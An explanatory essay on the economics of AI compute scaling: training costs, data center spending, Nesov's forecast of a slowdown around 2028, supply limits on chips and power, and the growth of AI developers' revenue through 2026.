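# Whether AI revenue can finance continued growth in AI computing power through the 2030s

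## What has to be paid for, and who disagrees about it

Modern AI systems run on very large numbers of specialized chips, and their developers have made them more capable mainly by using more and better chips each year. The computing power that trains and runs these systems is called compute. It is measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP, short for floating-point operations) or in chips of a standard type, usually Nvidia's H100. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the compute behind the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Bigger budgets account for most of that growth, so whether it can continue through the 2030s depends largely on how fast companies that sell AI can raise their revenue and how long investors will pay for what revenue does not cover.

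Total AI capital expenditure (capex, companies' yearly spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers) was on course to approach $1 trillion annualized in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the share from hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centers, at nearly $700 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) gives run rates (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of more than $47 billion for Anthropic in May 2026 and more than $25 billion for OpenAI in February. Dividing these revenues by total capex would be misleading, because Anthropic and OpenAI probably used only 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest served cloud customers, smaller developers and the recommendation algorithms behind social media feeds.

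### Training, inference and the price of a run

To train a model, a program feeds it enormous amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers to improve its outputs. One continuous job of this kind, called a training run, can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Inference is running the finished model for users. A developer pays for training before it can sell the model, then pays for inference each time a customer uses it.

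A training run costs far less than the data center in which it takes place, because the chips can still be used when the run is over. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, while the run itself cost about $40 million. The figure for the run includes electricity and only the value that the chips lost during the weeks or months of training. The paper assumes that a chip is worth about 72% of its price a year after purchase, because newer chips offer more performance for the same money. A simpler method multiplies the hours of chip time by the hourly price of renting a chip from a cloud company. It gives costs about twice as high on average, which is probably too high for developers that own their chips or rent them on private terms.

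Training runs have been getting longer, by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, but Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to let one go on for more than about nine months. A data center works for years, so a single run uses only part of its working life. A one-gigawatt data center needs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI's cost model spreads the construction cost over the life of the equipment, which brings the total to about $8.5 billion a year. Three months' use of the data center would therefore cost a little over $2 billion, or about one eighteenth of the cost of building it.

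A company may easily be able to afford a training run but not the data center it runs in. In that case, someone else has to build the data center and recover the money through rent over time. The final run is also a small part of the compute a developer uses. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a minority of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and inference takes more compute on top of that. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the cost of the most expensive run so far at hundreds of millions of dollars. That figure is right, but it is a poor guide to how much capital the industry has to raise.

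### Spending times price-performance

The compute that a company obtains equals the dollars it spends multiplied by the compute that each dollar buys. The second factor is price-performance, measured in inflation-adjusted dollars. The same relation holds for yearly growth:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

If a company spends 2.5 times as much on compute as the year before, and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much, its compute grows 3.5 times. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, spending contributes almost three quarters of that growth. If spending stayed flat, compute would grow 1.4 times a year, and a tenfold increase would take almost seven years instead of less than two.

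Measured growth in computing power roughly matches growth in spending multiplied by growth in chip performance per dollar. Epoch AI's dashboard shows the cost of training runs rising by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. The product is 5.2, close to the measured fivefold annual growth in training compute. Across the industry, hyperscaler capex has grown about 70% a year, and 1.7 times 1.49 gives 2.5, which matches the annual growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter. Some of this agreement is luck, since the series start in different years and the hyperscalers are not the only buyers. The spending factor for training runs is especially uncertain. Cottier and colleagues measured 2.4 times a year from 2016, and the roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4 that Poleg reports works out to only about a doubling each year. Developers now publish little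 about their largest models, so it is hard to say which of these estimates is most accurate.

There is also a gap between frontier runs growing fivefold and an industry growing two and a half times. Leading developers can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if Anthropic and OpenAI together started with 20% of the industry's compute and kept growing a third faster than everyone else, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, their growth would nearly match the industry's, and the relevant spending would be the industry's total.

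Price-performance is the steadier factor over long periods, though it moves in jumps. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of all AI chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them and found that this ratio grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The ratio barely changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over the market. The calculation uses peak performance from specification sheets and the price of the chip alone, so the gain for a complete data center on real work may differ. Price-performance also depends partly on spending, because chip makers pay for research out of sales. If sales stopped growing, chips might improve more slowly.

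### Why the pace matters to forecasts

Many AI forecasts assume that capabilities grow with compute. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the automation startup Mechanize, gave a rough version of this argument in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *AGI is still 30 years away*. He said AI compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in about a decade, and a major new capability had appeared about once every three orders of magnitude, starting with game playing, then fluent language, then abstract reasoning and code. Full automation of remote work, meaning every job a person can do from a computer, may need several more such steps.

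If breakthroughs arrive at random, on average once per three orders of magnitude of growth in compute, the chance of one in a given year depends on how fast compute grows. At 3.5 times a year, or about 0.54 orders of magnitude, the chance is about 17%. At 1.4 times a year, it is about 5%. Breakthroughs surely do not arrive this neatly, but it is hard to avoid concluding that slower growth makes them less likely in any given year. A forecaster who expects growth in compute to slow around 2030, and who has not seen the decisive capability by then, should give each later year a lower probability than the years before the slowdown.

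*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies the assumption to the measured time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a given reliability. Its central formula multiplies the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth by expected compute growth. With growth counted in orders of magnitude, a fall in compute growth from 3.5 to 1.4 times a year would stretch a doubling time of four months to about fifteen. The paper itself uses OpenAI's internal projections of its compute spending up to 2030 and holds growth constant afterwards. The delays are longest for long tasks and high reliability, because the easier milestones come while compute is still growing fast.

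Patel objected to this assumption in the same interview, arguing that chatbots and reasoning models each took perhaps 1% of additional compute on top of an existing model, so whatever is missing now might also take little compute. Besiroglu answered that the step looks small only because years of scaling came first, and that in 2015 the same reasoning model would have looked out of reach. That seems right about the past, but the existing base may already be large enough for the next step, and nobody can currently check. Most research compute goes to experiments, so slower growth in compute would also slow the search for better methods. The effect would probably come late. One commenter on Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a forum post about the end of fast scaling, guessed that a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 would become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032.

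### Two views of the money

Short-timeline forecasters, of whom the best known is Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expect AI to match people at nearly all cognitive work within about ten years. They think partial automation, in which AI does some tasks of many jobs while people do the rest, already brings in money, and that each improvement brings in more. Nesov, referring to that scenario, describes how reliable agents would lead to much more revenue and investment, so that the largest training systems would not stall for years at around $100 billion each. He does not claim to know that this will happen soon, and doubts that even the leading companies have evidence to settle it. These forecasters can also point to how easy borrowing has been so far. Lenders have put up nearly $50 billion for data centers and chips that Anthropic will rent, under a plan the company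 announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year.

Long-timeline forecasters expect the same capabilities to take decades, and doubt that the money will keep growing for long enough. Ege Erdil, Besiroglu's co-founder, told Patel that he expected AI to be able to do all remote work around 2045; Besiroglu's date was about five years earlier. Besiroglu thought that perhaps three or four orders of magnitude of scaling remained before data centers, power plants and chip factories would take a sizable fraction of world output, and he questioned whether the economy could sustain that. Nesov calculates that growth will become hard to sustain earlier, at about 2029, unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then. This limit is an investment ceiling, a level of spending that investors will not exceed until revenue has grown enough to justify it. Erdil has changed his view somewhat.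 In a 2025 podcast comparing forecasts with Matthew Barnett, then his colleague at Epoch AI, he said that the labs' revenue had grown faster than he expected, and that he had learned more from this than from the models' success at mathematics. Barnett, whose median forecast was 10 to 15 years, expected most of the value to come from AI doing ordinary work across the whole economy.

Both camps treat revenue as evidence but disagree about how much would be enough. Besiroglu said that $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI would not change his mind very much, but $500 billion would.

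### Profit, high spending and growing spending

People debating whether there is an AI bubble often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether AI companies will become profitable, whether spending on AI will stay high, and whether that spending will keep growing.

Profit is neither necessary nor sufficient for growth in compute. Late in 2025, Anthropic's optimistic projection for the year was a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, taxes and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to reporting by The Information cited by Epoch AI. Its spending on compute has nevertheless been growing about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A loss-making company can keep expanding as long as somebody funds it, and profit matters here because it affects what investors will fund next. A company could also become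 profitable by holding its compute budget flat, but it would then stop contributing to the scaling trend.

Growth in computing power can slow sharply even if spending stays high. Suppose the industry's purchases of compute had been growing 3.5-fold a year and its budget then froze, while price-performance kept improving 1.4-fold a year and no old chips were retired. The total stock would grow 2-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third, with annual growth gradually falling towards 1.4-fold. Construction would not crash. Epoch AI likewise expects no "wall" if capex levels off, because the stock would grow for years, chips would improve and companies would go on training new models.

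Scaling can continue at its old pace only if spending keeps growing at close to its old rate. Epoch AI estimates that once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of the industry's compute, quadrupling their compute every year would require the whole industry's capex to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

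## Why spending on compute is expected to hit a ceiling

If capital spending on AI doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $32 trillion in 2032, roughly the size of the US economy. Forecasters agree that growth therefore has to slow at some point, but they disagree about when, and about whether AI will be valuable enough by then for the slowdown not to matter much.

### An early cap of 1% of GDP

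Some forecasters built a spending limit into their models before the current boom. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She assumed the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion by 2025, and that this cost would then double every two years up to a maximum of 1% of the largest country's GDP. She based the maximum on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She also considered basing it on a share of world output, but expected less coordination at that scale and had fewer historical cases to go by.

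US GDP is now a little above $30 trillion, so Cotra's cap of 1% of GDP allows about $300 billion for a single training run, and at her growth rate developers would reach it only in the 2040s. The cap is much looser than it looks because it applies to the cost of one run. If using a data center for three months costs about one eighteenth as much as building it, as in Epoch AI's cost model, a $300 billion run would need more than $5 trillion worth of data centers. US investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking had already reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. But that investment pays for every run and for inference, so spending on any single run is still far below Cotra's cap.

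### Nesov's calculation

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov gets a much earlier date from the cost of a frontier training system, by which he means all the chips, networking and buildings a developer uses to train its largest model.

| Year | Training system | Speed (FLOP per second) | Cost to build |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | about 24,000 A100 chips (GPT-4) | 7 × 10^18 | not estimated |
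| 2024 | about 100,000 H100 chips | 1 × 10^20 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips (OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas) | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | on trend | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion |
| 2030 | on trend | not estimated | $770 billion |

Speed rises about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55 times a year. To see how much of this comes from higher spending, Nesov compares the prices of the 2024 and 2026 systems. The 2024 system cost about $45,000 per H100, including its share of the building. A Blackwell chip costs about $55,000 on the same basis but is 2.5 times as fast, so compute equal to one H100 costs $22,000. Price-performance therefore doubled in two years, or rose about 1.42 times a year, close to the longer-run estimate of 1.39 he takes from Epoch AI. The cost of the whole system rose 2.35 times a year over the same period, and the last two rows of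 the table continue that rate. Nesov considers a $140 billion system "borderline plausible" but thinks a $770 billion one probably cannot happen unless AI has become much more capable by then.

With a flat budget, compute would grow only about 1.4 times a year. Six years at the old pace give 3.55^6, or roughly 2,000 times as much compute. At the new pace, the same increase takes

ln(2,000) / ln(1.4) ≈ 22.6 years,

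so the growth of 2022–2028 would repeat itself only around 2050. The second 2,000-fold increase might also be worth less than the first. By Nesov's estimate, a model trained on the $140 billion system could make good use of 1,400 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web pages, held about 240 trillion before 2023. Developers would have to repeat their data many times or spend the compute on something else, such as video or training in reasoning.

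Nesov presents $140 billion as a judgment about the most investors would spend on one system. The date of the slowdown depends little on this amount, because costs growing 2.35 times a year rise tenfold in 2.7 years. Even if investors would fund a $1.4 trillion system, the slowdown should still come by about 2031. The growth rate matters more. An Epoch AI study of 500 systems, covered in ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*, found that the number of chips in leading systems and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6 times a year, so total compute grew about 2.6 times a year. The study projected that a single site would cost up to $200 billion within a few years. On a slower trend like this one, the ceiling would come later.

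This argument holds only if AI has not become a transformative commercial success by about 2029. Nesov wrote in the comments that he did not particularly expect that scenario, but could not confidently rule it out. He does not say how much revenue would count as transformative, though for AI that stays near its 2025 level he suggests on the order of $100 billion a year, roughly what today's technology giants take in. One commenter replied that estimates of the total market are speculative, whereas investors can look at revenue from last year's data centers before they pay for next year's. This seems right, so the ceiling could move every year as new revenue figures come in.

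### Objections to the 2050 date

One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* pointed out that Nvidia's very high profit margins may not last, and that a data center full of Nvidia chips would cost 30 to 60% less if they mostly disappeared. Nesov replied with a rough estimate that a site with 100,000 H100s costs about $49,000 per chip, including about $34,000 for the chip's share of a server. Even if 90% of the server price were margin, removing it would cut the total cost by 62%. If compute per dollar grows 1.4 times a year, that would save 2.8 of the more than 22 years of ordinary progress otherwise needed. He later put the margin at only about a quarter of the cost of a newer data center, in which case removing it would save less than a year.

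If chip sellers cut their margins before 2029, the extra compute would arrive while growth is still fast and make the later slowdown look sharper. Cheaper chips would not lower the dollar ceiling on spending, since a company with $140 billion to spend would buy more of them.

Another commenter started from the factories instead of the budget. Chip makers cut chips from round wafers of silicon, so one can estimate the compute in a training run from the area of silicon they produce:

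training compute = performance per unit of area × area produced × share of chips in the run × length of the run

The commenter expected performance per area to grow 1.35 times a year over the following three years, production 1.65 times and the largest run's share of all chips 1.5 times. If the length of the run doesn't change, its computing power would grow 3.3 times a year, close to Nesov's 3.55. Production and the largest run's share cannot keep growing that fast. The share cannot exceed 100%, and AI chip production has grown quickly partly by taking over spare capacity. In 2025, AI chips used only 5 to 10% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of them. Once the spare capacity is gone, production growth depends on building new factories. The commenter's long-run guess was 1.3 times a year for production and 1.2 times for performance,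 or about 1.55 times in total.

Nesov reached almost the same number using the dot-com boom as a precedent. The largest telecommunications projects around 2000 cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the largest technology companies could afford about $80 billion a year. If the biggest spenders of 2050 are likewise three times as large as those of the late 2020s, and put two years of capital spending into one training system, that system would cost $840 billion. Spending would then grow by a factor of about 1.1 a year, and multiplying that by 1.4 gives roughly 1.55. The second 2,000-fold increase would finish around 2045, five years earlier than in the original post.

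The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both people chose round numbers and had seen each other's estimates. The choice between their growth rates also makes little difference to most forecasts. If one major capability arrives, on average, with each thousandfold increase in compute, growth of 1.55 times a year instead of 1.4 raises the yearly chance of one only from about 5% to 6%. Nesov expected many AI companies to go bankrupt in the early 2030s and spending to recover from a lower level, so growth in a few of those years could be slower than his original calculation implies.

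The slowdown could be worse than Nesov calculated, because chip research might suffer once sales stop growing. Nesov agreed that this would strengthen his conclusion, but noted that advances in chip manufacturing take many years, so research funded during the boom could still pay off in the 2030s. Another participant tried to derive the 1.4 figure from its components and got 1.25 times a year for performance per area and 1.1 times for cheaper silicon, though part of the 1.1 came from a one-time fall in Nvidia's margin. Nobody in the discussion claimed to know whether these rates would last through two decades of flat spending, and it would be surprising if they did.

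Slower growth in compute also takes time to affect capabilities. The commenter who predicted a slowdown by 2029 expected it to become obvious only in 2031 or 2032, because companies need time to learn how to use much larger systems and researchers keep finding better methods on the computers they already have. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that even if all growth in compute and all hiring stopped at once, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. If models kept improving for a few years after budgets leveled off, revenue could keep growing while costs stayed flat, and investors might then be willing to raise the ceiling on spending.

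### Chips, memory and power

The supply of chips can limit spending on compute, however much money companies have. At least one commenter on Nesov's post expected factory capacity to become a problem around 2028, but memory became a problem sooner. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor, and only three companies make it. According to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to maintain strong earnings* (2026), Sean Hwang of the credit rating agency Moody's said that the two Korean manufacturers could not supply as much memory as the big data center owners wanted throughout 2026, and that the data center owners would have invested more without the shortage. Key4biz's *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027* reports, citing a Moody's outlook, that buyers have already reserved almost all AI memory for 2027 and 2028.

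Hwang's statement is fairly direct evidence that supply, not investors' patience, limited spending in 2026, but it doesn't show how much more the companies would have spent with more supply. Báo Mới's *Chi tiêu cho AI của các tập đoàn công nghệ lớn* reports that Moody's expects spending growth to slow in 2027 as investors pay more attention to returns, so both limits may soon apply at once.

Delays in getting electricity are a bigger problem for data centers than its price. Epoch AI's cost model is based on a data center with one gigawatt of computing hardware. Epoch AI assumes that the data center runs at 71% of capacity on average, that it uses 14% more power than the hardware alone, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity then costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total yearly cost of $8.5 billion. Tripling the price of electricity would raise that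 total by only about 14%, so an owner can afford to pay much more to get power sooner.

The grid often cannot deliver electricity early at any price. A connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs, according to Key4biz, so developers of several US projects plan to generate their own electricity. In an extreme case, Meta's Hyperion site will need ten gas-fired power plants with a combined capacity of more than seven gigawatts, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana*. Gas plants avoid the queue for the grid, but they also take time to build, and the schedule then depends on turbines, pipelines and permits.

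Local opposition could add to these delays. Key4biz interprets the US midterm elections of November 2026 as a demand for stricter regulation of data centers and more public participation in new projects. The elections are weak evidence of this because people voted on many other things, and it is too early to say what rules will follow. But a county can stop a project by refusing a permit, and a higher budget does not fix that.

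The largest data centers have gone from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a company could respond to good revenue in 2027 by opening a new data center in 2029, if it can get the chips and the power. But because construction takes this long, companies have to commit most of the money for 2028 before they know what they will earn in 2027.

### How scarcity raises the price

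If supply cannot keep up with budgets, the extra money goes into higher prices. Suppose buyers have 2.5 times as much money as the year before, and chips would normally provide 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, so buyers expect 3.5 times as much compute. If factories can deliver only 2.5 times as much, buyers bid against each other until that amount costs their entire budget. Each dollar then buys only as much compute as it did the year before, and suppliers keep the whole benefit of the better chips.

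In such a year, a dollar of revenue pays for less growth in an AI developer's compute. To expand its compute 3.5 times, the developer would have to spend 3.5 times as much, instead of 2.5 times, and outbid other buyers for the chips. The industry as a whole could not expand that much. Similarly, Moody's expects shortages of chips and power to make US data centers slower and more expensive to build than their owners planned, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026).

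Some of the money spent on AI is going to memory makers' profits. Korea Investors Service, a Korean rating agency, expects Samsung and SK hynix to earn a combined operating profit of nearly 200 trillion won (about $150 billion) in 2027 even if AI investment slows, up from less than 50 trillion in 2025, The Korea Times reports. Both companies also sell memory for phones and ordinary computers, and some of the increase comes from higher volumes. But profits can hardly quadruple in an industry that is short of capacity unless prices rise a lot. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar improved 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, but higher memory prices may make that rate too optimistic for the following two years.

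High prices also fund new factories. When these open, prices should fall, and quickly if investors have lost interest by then. Some of the compute that shortages prevent in 2027 could then be bought cheaply in the early 2030s, a one-time gain like the one from lower Nvidia margins. Shortages can also delay the ceiling. If a lack of memory and power delays a $140 billion system from 2028 to 2030, its developer has two more years of revenue to justify it. This helps only if customers are still paying more each year and the delay has not made the system much more expensive.

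### The largest sites of 2026 and 2028

Nesov's forecast for 2026, the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s for $22–28 billion, was good. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, OpenAI's site in Abilene had computing capacity equal to 1.02 million H100s on November 1, 2026, with 824 megawatts of power for its hardware and an estimated cost of $31.2 billion. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is larger, at 1.475 million H100 equivalents and 1,246 megawatts in Epoch AI's latest figures.

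Epoch AI's cost estimates come to about $38 million per megawatt at almost every site, which suggests that they were calculated from its power estimates and not from what the owners paid. The difference between Nesov's cost figures and Epoch AI's is therefore not evidence that prices rose. The power estimates are also uncertain, falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

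Growth up to 2026 also fits Nesov's trend. The record for computing capacity at one site grew about 3.3 times a year after August 2024, though Epoch AI simulations that allowed for errors in the data gave rates from 2.3 to 5.1. The record for power doubled every ten months, or 2.3 times a year. If the cost per megawatt stayed roughly constant, spending on the largest site also grew about 2.3 times a year, very close to Nesov's 2.35.

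The plans for 2028 fall well short of his path. The table lists the five largest planned sites in Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking, with each site's cost calculated at $38 million per megawatt.

| Site | Planned power for hardware | Completion | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 | $86 billion |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 | $73 billion |
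| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 | $67 billion |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 | $62 billion |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 | $58 billion |

At the same price, Nesov's $140 billion system would need about 3,700 megawatts. Fairwater Wisconsin may cost more than the table suggests, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that a Microsoft Fairwater site would cost more than $100 billion. Even so, the cost of the largest site would grow by a factor of only about 1.5 to 1.7 a year between late 2026 and mid-2028. The gap in compute is wider. Nesov's 2028 system equals about 15 million H100s, while Hyperion, the largest site in Epoch AI's June projections, would equal 3.7 million at the start of that year.

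In the comments on *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov had already doubted that sites would stay on trend. He thought two gigawatts in 2028 was more likely than five, and expected five-gigawatt sites for a single AI company to appear between 2029 and 2031. Current plans are consistent with his estimates. Hyperion's projected cost of more than $200 billion is also above his figure of $140 billion, but the capacity planned for 2028 accounts for less than a third of that cost, so most of the spending would probably come later.

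Growth at a company's largest site can slow without its total spending falling, because the company can build at several sites. OpenAI's Stargate program, which it runs with Oracle and SoftBank, had about seven gigawatts of planned capacity across several sites by May 2026, with total investment estimated at more than $400 billion, according to Quartz (2026). Finding one gigawatt of power in each of seven places would be easier than finding seven gigawatts in one. A developer could connect several sites and train one model across them, but Epoch AI calls this uncommon and says companies have demonstrated it only below the frontier scale. If it starts to work well at full scale, the size of the largest site will no longer be a good indicator of the size of the largest training run.

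The schedule has also been slipping. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when Hyperion and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would bring growth back to trend around the end of the year. On October 30, it cut the projected capacity of the Cedar Rapids site from 3.67 million to 2.25 million H100 equivalents. A May 2026 summary of Epoch AI's data by Tech Jacks Solutions listed Fairwater for 2027, but Fairwater Wisconsin is now due in the second quarter of 2028.

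In a chart of the largest data centers, a pause caused by construction delays can look like an investment ceiling. Prices are a better guide to the cause. If investors were holding back, chip and memory makers would have unsold stock and need to offer discounts, but in late 2026 they had little left to sell for the next two years. That could change by 2028. JPMorgan expects total AI capex to almost double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off in 2028, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. If it is right, spending will stop growing about a year before Nesov's date, at the same time as much of the new supply becomes available.

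## How fast AI revenue can keep growing

If spending on data centers levels off in 2028, it can start growing again once AI companies earn enough to persuade investors to fund more. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together were taking in about $131 billion a year, and their combined quarterly revenue had grown five- to sixfold in a year. That growth is expected to slow, and estimates of when AI will become a $20 trillion industry can range from about 2030 to the next century, depending on how quick a slowdown one assumes.

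### Erdil's extrapolation from Nvidia's revenue

No benchmark measures how close AI is to doing every remote job, so *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) extrapolated AI revenue and asked when it would reach the amount that employers pay people for such work. Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and Dingel and Neiman (2020) estimated that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. US workers in these jobs therefore earn about $7.4 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of world output, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion worldwide. Erdil reduced this to $20 trillion because remote jobs make up a smaller share of wages in most other countries.

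Erdil based the trend on the revenue of Nvidia, which publishes accounts every quarter and sells chips to large technology companies as well as AI developers. Its annualized revenue had risen by about $20 billion every quarter since early 2023, reaching roughly $160 billion by early 2025. It would have to double seven times to reach $20 trillion. Erdil's constant-growth projection reached that level in seven to eight years, or a little over a year per doubling.

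Erdil expected growth to slow. If a company adds the same amount every quarter, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so its growth rate halves each time. On that path, Nvidia would need about 250 years, which he considered far too pessimistic. He settled on a growth rate that falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 1.4 years, the third takes 2 years and the seventh takes 8.5. All seven take 26 years. His forecast of about 20 years also rested on an estimate of the computing power of human brains.

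The length of the timeline depends on how severely growth slows. If the growth rate falls by 10% per doubling, seven doublings take just under 10 years. They take 15 years if it falls by 20%, and two decades if it falls by about 25%. Erdil wrote that the exact figure of 30% did not matter much because any slowdown would lead to timelines of several decades, but these figures show that his claim is too strong.

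Erdil used the internet as a precedent. He estimated that the combined revenue of internet companies grew from less than $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000, or about ten doublings in ten years. Their revenue is now below $10 trillion, and he counted at most two more doublings since 2000 after adjusting for inflation. If current revenue is near $10 trillion, the count is closer to three, because US prices have not quite doubled since 2000. Either way, growth slowed roughly tenfold after the dot-com boom.

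The history of internet revenue is good evidence that a fast-growing industry can slow down suddenly, but poor evidence that the growth rate falls steadily by 30% with each doubling of revenue. Internet revenue growth stayed high for a decade and then collapsed. Under the 30% rule, starting from 1990, the growth rate would have fallen to 3% of its original level after ten doublings. The collapse came when revenue was about $1.5 trillion in today's money, more than ten times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. An AI industry that followed the internet's path could double at least three more times before it slowed. But this is a single precedent, and the totals depend heavily on which businesses count as internet companies.

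A bigger problem is that Nvidia's revenue measures what AI companies spend, and some of that money comes from investors and lenders rather than customers. Nvidia's sales could double for years while the companies that buy its chips earn far too little to pay for them. Rising sales at Nvidia therefore cannot show that AI revenue will support further spending, and AI developers' revenue is a better guide.

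### AI Futures' link between revenue and capability

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a forecast that ties revenue to capability instead of time. It compared the annualized revenue of the leading AI developer with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks. Revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index:

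revenue = current revenue × 10^(points gained / 15)

The best models were gaining about 15 points a year, so the formula gives tenfold revenue growth a year. Anthropic's revenue had grown that fast for several years, but the group expected growth to slow soon and used 5 to 7 times a year as its median estimate of the current rate. At that rate, if the index keeps rising by 15 points a year, a tenfold increase in revenue would take a gain of about 18 to 21 points.

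This method has the advantage of giving a reason for revenue growth to slow. Suppose that half of the 15 points come from larger training runs and half from better methods. If growth in training compute fell from 3.5 to 1.4 times a year, compute's contribution would shrink from 7.5 points to 2, and the index would rise by 9.5 points a year. Revenue growth would fall to about 4.3 times a year if it started at 10, or to about 3.1 if it started at 6. The even split is only an illustration, and better methods would probably also arrive more slowly if researchers had less compute for experiments.

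The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its fit leaves out several causes of revenue growth. Even without better models, a developer can earn more by using a larger share of its compute to serve customers or by charging more for each unit of inference. The relation between the index and revenue might also not be exponential, and it cannot stay exponential for long, because at sixfold annual growth Anthropic's revenue would exceed today's world output in just over four years. The group uses the fit only to estimate the date of an earlier milestone, AI that can replace a leading company's own programmers. It gives more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programming, partly because nobody knows how much revenue a company would have at that milestone.

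The fit also leaves out competition. The leading developer can grow by taking customers from the others, which doesn't increase the industry's ability to pay for compute. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026, more than twice as fast as the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The record to December 2026

The best revenue figures come from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. US rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus, but figures for part of a year are normally unaudited. OpenAI is still private, so most public information about its revenue comes from anonymous sources in news reports.

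| Company | Period | Revenue | Growth | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2023 | $41 million | | annual accounts in prospectus |
| Anthropic | 2024 | $386 million | 9.4 times 2023 | annual accounts in prospectus |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.59 billion | 11.9 times 2024 | annual accounts in prospectus |
| Anthropic | first quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | | half-year total minus second quarter |
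| Anthropic | second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% in a quarter | company filing |
| Anthropic | third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% in a quarter | company filing |
| Anthropic | run rate, October 31, 2026 | $81 billion | 14% in a month | company filing |
| OpenAI | third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | nearly 50% in a quarter | unnamed source |
| OpenAI | run rate, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | none in two months | unnamed sources |
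| Nvidia | quarter to October 2025 | $57.0 billion | | company accounts |
| Nvidia | quarter to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 103% in a year | company accounts |

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* gives Anthropic's annual figures, and CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* gives its quarterly figures, both drawn from the filings. Anthropic's revenue growth accelerated every year until the middle of 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025), the company expected its run rate to reach at most about $26 billion in 2026. By the end of October, its run rate was three times that.

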